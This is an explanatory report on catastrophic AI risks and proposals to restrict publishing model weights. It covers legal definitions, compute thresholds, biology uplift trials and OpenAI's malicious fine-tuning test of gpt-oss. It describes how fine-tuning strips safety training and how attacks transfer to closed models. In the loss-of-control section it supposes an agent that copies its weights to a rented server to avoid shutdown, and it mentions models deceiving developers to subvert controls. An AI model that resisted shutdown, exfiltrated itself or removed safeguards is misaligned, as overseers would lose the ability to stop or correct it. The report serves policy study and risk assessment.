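# Catastrophic AI risks and proposals to restrict the release of model weights

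## Model weights and the two catastrophic risks: terms and official definitions

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, contains billions of them. In training, software shows the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word fragment with the actual one, and adjusts each weight to make its next guess slightly better. After trillions of fragments, the weights encode what the model can do. Anyone who has the files containing the weights, suitable chips and freely available software can run or alter the model.

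OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Customers send requests to the model and receive only its answers, so these models are called closed. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and Meta in the United States, have posted weights online for anyone to download, which makes those models open-weight. The term is narrower than "open source", since a developer can publish a model's weights but keep its training data and code private.

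Since 2023, governments have treated the publication of model weights as a security issue. Officials and researchers describe two main ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It could help people make or use weapons of mass harm, or it could escape human control. Gladstone AI, a consultancy that wrote a 2024 action plan for the US State Department, called these risks weaponization and loss of control. Publishing weights affects both. From 2024 to 2026, legislators, agencies and campaigners put forward laws, orders and bills to restrict, license, monitor or permit publication, some of which included prison sentences.

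### What publication changes

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, watch how customers use it and maintain its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help). Publishing the weights weakens or ends all three abilities.

The first control a developer loses by releasing a model's weights is the ability to withdraw the model. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can repair it or switch it off for every customer at once. Once strangers have copied the weights, nobody can recall the copies. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, describes a release of weights as something that cannot feasibly be reversed. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 paper by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, makes the same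 point, describing the lack of an "undo button".

Monitoring ends at the same moment. The operator of a closed model can see a suspicious run of questions and suspend the account. When someone runs a downloaded model on private hardware, the developer receives no requests and can't see how the model is used. NTIA noted that outsiders may learn of a dangerous modification only if the person who made it uploads the modified model.

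Safeguards come in two layers. Filters that check questions and answers are separate programs, and a person who downloads the weights can leave them out. The effects of the model's training to refuse dangerous requests are stored in the weights themselves. A user can remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, in this case ones where it complies. In a 2023 experiment that NTIA cites, Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 and kept its performance intact. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. The Centre for Future Generations describes a study in which well-meaning users did so through harmless-looking fine-tuning, and standard tests often missed the damage.

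Attackers can also bypass the safeguards of closed models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported in its second key update of November 2025 that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts at a model's safeguards. Researchers have also removed protections from GPT-4, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. But the operator of a closed model can respond by screening the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, adding safety examples to it and blocking known attacks. In NTIA's assessment, these countermeasures do not work reliably on published weights. The agency saw some promise in weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release, but added that experts had only a limited understanding of how robust such methods are.

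Attackers can also use published weights to develop methods that work on closed models. A technique that researchers found on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

### The benefits of open weights

Access to a model's weights lets attackers strip its safeguards, but it also lets universities study them. Academics, non-profits and individuals who could never afford to train a large model can examine the internals of a published one. NTIA credits Llama 2 with enabling outside research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of teaching models to behave as people want. Independent auditors need weights for most useful tests, and those who have them do not depend on the developer's goodwill, although weights alone do not allow an exhaustive audit.

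Privacy is a more everyday benefit. A hospital or a bank can run a downloaded model on its own machines, so sensitive records never go to an outside company. Security teams have fine-tuned open models to detect cyber threats. Users can also compress a model for one narrow task to make it cheaper to run.

Any company with servers can offer a published model, so no single seller sets the price, and a customer who dislikes one host can move to another. Some developers count on this. The Centre for Future Generations lists, among the motives for publication, making a capability cheap to raise demand for a company's other products. The size of the economic gain is much less certain. The Centre's paper gives figures only for related areas, such as an estimated €65–95 billion a year for the EU from open science in general and a long-run contribution of about 2.2% of national output from open-source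 software. The Centre acknowledges that studies of open-weight AI itself are scarce.

The size of these benefits and risks depends on how capable the published models are. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* placed open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A short gap helps honest users, but it also means a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may be available for download within months, without the closed model's protections.

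### Weapons uplift

Weapons uplift is the increase in a person's ability to make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons that comes from using AI. Suppose a person with no laboratory training repeatedly fails to produce a toxin, and a search engine returns only papers that he cannot interpret. A capable model could work out from his description what went wrong and tell him what to change, as an experienced colleague would.

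Published weights could increase that difference by giving him a version of the model that no longer refuses, and by letting someone else add knowledge that the developer had left out. Adding that knowledge may take only weeks. One example is Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences. According to a comment to NTIA from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, other people had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans, less than a month after its release. These viruses are not known to cause disease, and gene therapists use them, so the episode did no harm.

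Specialised biological AI tools are often already open. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of this year's edition of the Bengio review, reports that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, that 61.5% of those are fully open-source, and that only 3% of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards.

Someone with the information to build a weapon must still obtain materials and equipment and do the physical work, and a model may help little with the step that stops most people. Not every dangerous answer counts as uplift from a release, because the relevant measure for policy is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models, search engines and books already make possible.

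### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, a company might give an AI agent (a model that can run programs and take many steps online) the job of keeping a website running. The agent could then learn of a planned shutdown that would interrupt the job, copy its own weights to a rented server, and carry on there after staff switched off the original. Unlike weapons uplift, loss of control does not require a person with harmful aims.

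The developer of a closed model can stop it by cutting off the servers, provided that the weights have not left them. Once the weights are published, this no longer works, because anyone can start another copy. According to NTIA's *Glossary*, from the same 2024 report, users can also remove a model's safeguards and run it with wider permissions, in settings that its developer never intended. A user might, out of curiosity or malice, give an agent a bank account and instructions to keep itself running.

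NTIA called loss of control an "as-yet speculative" risk and declined to analyse it in depth. It based that judgement on the agents of 2024, which could not independently perform complex or open-ended tasks, so the judgement does not automatically apply to later systems. However, open weights could make loss of control less likely by helping outside researchers find out why models misbehave. Restricting publication also would not stop an agent from escaping its developer's control inside the laboratory before anyone has decided whether to publish it.

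### How official texts word the two risks

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". The term covers a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (here, weights) that performs at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation. A model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to perform such tasks, and safeguards do not exempt it. These last two provisions are especially relevant to published weights because they concern what a model could do after fine-tuning.

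President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. In 2026 a new order, number 14409, created a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new scheme as voluntary national security oversight that does not require a formal licence.

California counts casualties. Its SB 53 became law in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI legislation, contains the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

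- expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evasion of control by its developer or user.

The act excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot defend a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's published model gives the same one.

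The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's bill for federal oversight of frontier developers, borrows most of this wording, including the two figures. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that "is not publicly available". Under the bill, a fall in share prices does not count towards the billion dollars. The bill also gives releasing a model weight as an example of a "substantial modification", a change significant enough to call for an assessment of catastrophic risk.

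The larger difference between the House text and California's SB 53 is in how they define a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The House text drops that condition for both. SB 53 does include one kind of incident that requires no death or injury, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls outside a test and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

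The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It specifies four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It uses neither deaths nor money as a threshold. It describes loss of control more clearly than any of the other texts, as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of sources of risk includes a developer's release strategy and a model's vulnerability to the removal of its guardrails, both of which apply directly to open weights.

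The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a scientific review and sets no threshold for legal obligations. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the review classes biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and possible loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. The review also finds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

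| Text | Weapons | Loss of control | Deaths or dollars | Does loss of control count as an incident without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | Much lower barriers for non-experts | Evasion of human control by deception or obfuscation | None | The definition concerns abilities, not incidents |
| AGORA, copy of SB 53 (2025) | Expert-level assistance | Evasion of control by developer or user | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | No: requires death or bodily injury |
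| U.S. House of Representatives, FRONTIER Act text (July 2026) | Assistance that is not publicly available; includes cyber weapons | Evasion of control by developer or user | Same figures as SB 53 | Yes |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) | Attacks or accidents | Inability to direct, modify or shut down reliably | None | In part: escape of a model's weights is reportable |
| IISD, on the International AI Safety Report 2026 | A form of malicious use | A form of malfunction | None | Not a legal text |

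The differences matter most in a near miss. Suppose the agent that copies its weights to a rented server is a frontier model, and staff find the copy before anyone is harmed. In California, the developer would have no loss-of-control incident to report, although the clause on deception might apply if the agent had hidden its actions. Under the House text, the developer would have a loss-of-control incident to report. The European code treats "(self-)exfiltration", the transfer of weights out of secure storage by an outsider or by the model itself, as a serious cybersecurity breach. The reporting schedule in *AI Act Documents*, an online edition of the code, gives signatories five days to report it, compared with ten days for a death.

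A chemical attack that could injure at most 30 people and do little damage to property would fall below the threshold for catastrophic risk in both American texts, while the European wording has no such threshold. A numerical threshold tells a company more exactly what the law covers, but applying it requires forecasting casualties from an event that has never happened, which nobody can do reliably.

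### Pandemics and nuclear war, or normal technology

Researchers disagree about whether either risk is comparable to the great catastrophes. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A year later, current and former employees of frontier companies warned of risks including the loss of control of autonomous systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes their warning at the start.

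Societies usually make a technology safe by learning from its accidents, but this fails if the first accident could kill millions. People who accept the comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons therefore favour acting before the evidence is complete, and tend to favour limits on who may hold the most dangerous models. The Centre for Future Generations applies this reasoning to open weights, arguing that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far does not show that releases are safe, and that a society that waits for proof may get it too late.

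Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the comparison in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will arrive over decades because companies, professions and regulators adopt new methods slowly. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. On loss of control, they distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues aims at odds with those of its makers, as the most speculative of the risks they consider.

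They argue that no amount of safety training can reliably separate legitimate requests from misuse, because the model lacks the necessary context. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it. The better defences come later, from email filters and alert recipients. Similarly, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not a customer used AI. Executive Order 14110 sought to encourage such screening.

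From this the two authors conclude that governments should build resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm, and be wary of nonproliferation, their term for restricting who may have powerful models. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce and would concentrate the technology in a few companies whose failures would then affect everyone.

The two camps overlap more than their language suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which takes both risks seriously, also gives societal resilience a critical role, according to IISD. For model weights, the dispute that matters is whether defences such as DNA screening can keep up with what models make possible. If they can, publishing weights adds little danger and much value. If they cannot, it matters a great deal that a government can lift a mistaken restriction but cannot undo a mistaken release.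 This is a good reason to test models before release, but a weaker reason for a lasting ban, because a ban also prevents research and competition, and those losses grow each year it stays in place.

### Compute thresholds

A law on dangerous models needs a way to identify them, preferably before anyone builds them. Most of the texts above use a compute threshold, a legal trigger that depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication. Developers can estimate the total before training, and more computation has generally produced more capable models.

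A common rule of thumb gives the total from two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The six comes from the work that each parameter causes for each token: about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out the correction. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model of 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

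6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That figure is almost four times the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk, and well under half the 10^26 threshold used in Executive Order 14110, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act text. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the EU threshold captured all the frontier models of July 2025. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP with a model of the same size. The executive order also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster, running at full theoretical speed, would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

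Many newer open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the weights for each token, so the calculation must use only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. If all its parameters were active, the figure would be about 6 × 10^25. Outsiders can repeat the calculation for any later model whose developer publishes its active parameter and training token counts.

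The rule covers only the main training run. SB 53 and the House text also count the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a model can start below the threshold and cross it after further training.

Compute is still only a rough measure of danger. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a small specialised model can be more hazardous than a large general one. To address the second problem, the executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. In SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Compute also doesn't measure safeguards. The $200 fine-tuning of Llama 2 changed what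 the model would do but barely changed its total compute.

Lawmakers have therefore provided for revising these definitions. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act text would let a Commerce Department official raise the federal threshold but not lower it, which would work if dangerous models keep getting larger but not if they get smaller.

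Both texts add a financial test for their heavier duties. SB 53 imposes these duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The House text's first tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A developer that gives its weights away and earns little from them could train a model above the compute threshold and still avoid most of the obligations.

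## Tests of whether AI helps people make weapons

A compute threshold identifies large models, but finding out whether a model would help anyone make a weapon requires testing the model or people using it. Most published tests concern biology. Researchers run trials with novices, experts write and grade sets of difficult questions, and developers compare their own models with a danger level they defined in advance.

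### How researchers measure uplift

A trial with people is the most direct method. Researchers recruit novices, give half of them access to a model, and compare how many in each half complete a practical task. The results reflect common mistakes that can keep novices from benefiting from the model, such as asking the wrong question, believing a wrong answer, or making errors in the hands-on work.

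Trials also miss some of what a determined attacker could do, because volunteers practise on harmless substitutes and stop after a few weeks. They are also slow. The largest laboratory trial so far cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to a researcher who helped to run it and wrote about it for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. Companies launched four new frontier models during the trial.

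Question sets are quicker to use because a developer can run the same questions on every new model. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built one of the best known, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. These scores measure what a model knows but don't show whether a beginner could get that knowledge out of it and act on it.

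High scores have also made the question sets less useful. When models did worse than experts, developers could cite the results as a sign that the risk was low. A METR piece notes that models now beat experts on most of these sets, so the scores no longer offer that reassurance, but they do not prove danger either.

Developers' threshold tests draw on both methods. A company writes down an ability that would call for stronger protection, such as helping a novice make a known weapon. Before a release, its staff use scores, trial results and specialists' opinions to decide whether the model has that ability. They can consider evidence too sensitive to publish. But the company defines the threshold, chooses the tests and judges the outcome, and outsiders can check only what it discloses.

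### The laboratory trial of 2025

Before 2025, hardly anyone had tested uplift in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one early attempt, which recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work. These early studies had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 participants, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

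Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. After four hours of training in using AI models, 77 were randomly assigned to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks together were a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and they used a virus not known to cause disease. Staff gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions, so participants had to find the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

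The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' safety filters, much as someone with a downloaded model could. The team registered its main measure before the trial began, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Across all participants, there was no statistically significant difference between the groups on any single task.

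Some of the secondary results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a wider gap that did reach statistical significance. The team also divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

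Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Why the trial leaves the question open

Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence, and the two groups differed by one person in the main comparison. The team had expected far more people to finish. It chose the number of participants to detect a gap between assumed completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group.

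So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the success rate would rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect an effect that large only about 36% of the time, and a tripling of the odds about 73% of the time.

The team also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been if more novices had finished. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices would complete a task unaided, about 28 would complete it with AI under the central estimate. The range runs from about 15, which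 would mean that AI made success less likely, to about 52. The team estimated a roughly 85% chance that AI helped at all.

A ratio for one task also doesn't measure how much AI helps someone make a virus. If AI helped equally and independently with each of three tasks, a ratio of 1.42 per task would compound to almost 2.9 (1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42). The team estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

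The trial did make very large effects unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. That gain of 15 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the result, in which four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded. But the forecast ratio between the two groups' success rates, 2.25, is within the trial's uncertainty range. Most clearly, the forecasters underestimated how hard the work would be for both groups.

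In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents judged that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. Fivefold is well above the range in the 2025 trial. A smaller ratio could still matter if many people tried to make weapons, but it would matter very little if their chance of success without AI was close to zero.

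A real novice would face more obstacles than the participants, who had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and worked on separate tasks that were in places simpler than the real ones. But the study may also understate what a novice could do with AI, because 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and a patient attacker might have longer than eight weeks to learn. More practice at asking questions might not have changed much, though, since heavier use of the models did not predict better results.

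The trial also does not cover trained biologists. METR's author calls for studies of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons, but warns that these will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure. Experts also need less help than novices, so even modest assistance might get them further.

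### Wrong answers or clumsy hands

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), which appeared in the same month as the laboratory results, found a far larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices worked through eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who used the internet on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

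The multiplier makes the novices sound more competent than they were. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives their accuracy as about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Still, nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Researchers disagree about why an advantage on paper did not carry over to the laboratory. One explanation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and struggle to put into words, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach such skills better than text, which would fit the popularity of YouTube. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, the help novices get from AI will grow only slowly as models improve.

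The other explanation is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined this possibility with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks, focusing on one part of the DNA task that was done at a desk. Participants had to pick the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct pieces and 12 of them (21%) had finished the task, which suggested that most had failed during the lab work.

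The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some of them wrong, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had worked with a combination and a method that could have succeeded. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%, about twice the earlier rate. The 29 may have been more careful workers, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone else up to 41%. But the finding weakens the claim that lack of manual skill explains the trial's result.

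Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, also from SecureBio, partly supports them. It reports that AI agents matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that required biological creativity. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that security planners therefore rely too much on inexperience to prevent misuse.

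A comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published one as of early November 2026. It is reasonable to expect a larger effect than in 2025 because the models' advice has improved, but no one has measured how much of that improvement carries over when novices do the laboratory work.

A METR proposal calls for running such trials about twice a year and relying on question sets in between. If a trial uncovers a problem, the company can tighten its safeguards. According to the proposal, this plan depends on a release being at least partly reversible, so it does not work for releases that "cannot be rolled back". Published weights are the clearest example. Their developer needs the evidence before release, when a slow trial is hardest to fit in.

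### Developers' own thresholds

For models newer than those in the trial, much of the public evidence comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making existing weapons and CB-2, a much higher bar, for help with making new ones. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now reaches CB-2 only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

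In its June 2026 system card, a report published alongside the model, Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities but concludes that it does not cross the CB-2 threshold. The company calls the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. Even below that threshold, it says, Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who might already have trained staff and a laboratory.

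Anthropic has reached the same conclusion about later models. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. It also concluded that Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, could not replace the rare expertise that CB-2 describes. In an outside review of that decision on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR pointed out that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive evaluations. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since a sequence-design task in May 2026.

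All of these are the developer's own judgements. "Treats as" means that the company has adopted the precautions for a level, which it can do once it can no longer rule the ability out, without showing that a novice could use the model to make a weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule it out. A finding that a model is below a threshold deserves more outside checking than a finding that it is dangerous, because it permits a release, whereas saying a model is dangerous adds to the company's costs.

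The definitions can also change. According to ConductAtlas, an earlier version of CB-2 referred to assistance for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic describes the change to the present wording as a clarification, but replacing the world's best specialists appears to be a harder test for a model to meet than assisting a moderately resourced team. The June 2026 finding about well-resourced attackers falls between the two.

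To keep its closed models from helping people make weapons, Anthropic puts filters between the models and customers. In its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5, a model for general customers, Anthropic acknowledged that these filters would sometimes block harmless requests. A developer planning a comparable open-weight release would have to judge the model on what it can do without such filters.

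### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced that problem in 2025, when it prepared to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are a poor guide to how a model behaves after someone modifies it. OpenAI's researchers built a dangerous version themselves and tested it before the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which it calls malicious fine-tuning.

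OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods to produce versions of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused requests. They then tried to make one version, which had web access, as capable as possible in biology, and another as capable as possible in hacking. They kept the altered weights private.

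Two comparisons mattered for the decision. The first was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help with known threats. The second comparison was with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi K2) and Alibaba, which anyone could already download.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. It did well on written questions but worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with web access. It scored below o3 on every hacking test. Every model scored zero in the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints.

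OpenAI considered the marginal risk of publishing the weights. It concluded that publication might add a little to the biological abilities already available for download but would not advance the frontier much, and it released the weights.

The altered gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and o3 was one of the models that the AI group in the laboratory trial could use. Novices with the altered gpt-oss might therefore have done about as well as that group, although nobody has tested this and ease of use could make a difference.

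The study has several weaknesses, many of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. They used little training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins, and no novices took part. The researchers also did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so the study understates what those models could do and, if anything, exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

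If developers judge each new model only by how much more dangerous it is than the last one published, a series of small increases can still add up to a dangerous level. The paper warns of this and recommends that developers consider absolute risk too. It also predicts that, if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach OpenAI's High level.

The comparison used o3 as its reference point, which OpenAI itself had judged to be below High. By July 2025, OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The gpt-oss result supports only one release, in August 2025. A developer who wants to publish a model of the class that Anthropic now treats as CB-1 would have to repeat the comparison and could well get a different result.

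### Filtering dangerous material out of training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights. A developer could instead try to prevent the model from learning it by leaving certain documents out of the training data. Someone who later removed the model's refusals would then get less dangerous information from it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using automated filters to remove texts related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the others on tests of the hazardous topics and about as well on unrelated tests.

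The team then attacked its own models by training them further on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. This is a considerable advance for open weights because the protection does not depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Misuse now requires a longer project and the right documents, rather than a small fine-tuning job.

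The team found in its own tests that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone placed it in the prompt or let the model search for it. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their altered biology model to the end of refusals and to web browsing. Filtering would leave such a model with less dangerous knowledge to reveal once it stopped refusing, but would not stop it from finding dangerous information online.

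The same study gives an example of filtering that made little difference. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but not when training o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. The two models performed about equally well in biology. Halving the text on a subject evidently leaves enough for a model to learn it, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested something closer to removal.

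It is also uncertain how well filtering works on larger models. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters can reason further from textbook biology and might reconstruct some of what the filter removed. Filtering also removes material that vaccine researchers need. It must happen before an expensive training run, so it cannot be applied to models that are already public. The Evo episode also showed that specialists can restore missing knowledge when they have the data.

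For a release decision, filtering therefore works best as one of several safeguards. It is most useful when the danger comes from specific, hard-to-find facts, and much less useful when it comes from a general skill such as programming. Work on the remaining gaps continues, as the title of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) indicates. No developer can yet point to a method that reliably keeps dangerous abilities out of a large published model.

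### Cyber weapons

Hacking is easier to test than biology, because the model can do the work itself, without a laboratory or a novice to carry out the experiments. Researchers can build a simulated computer network, have an AI agent attack it and measure how far it gets.

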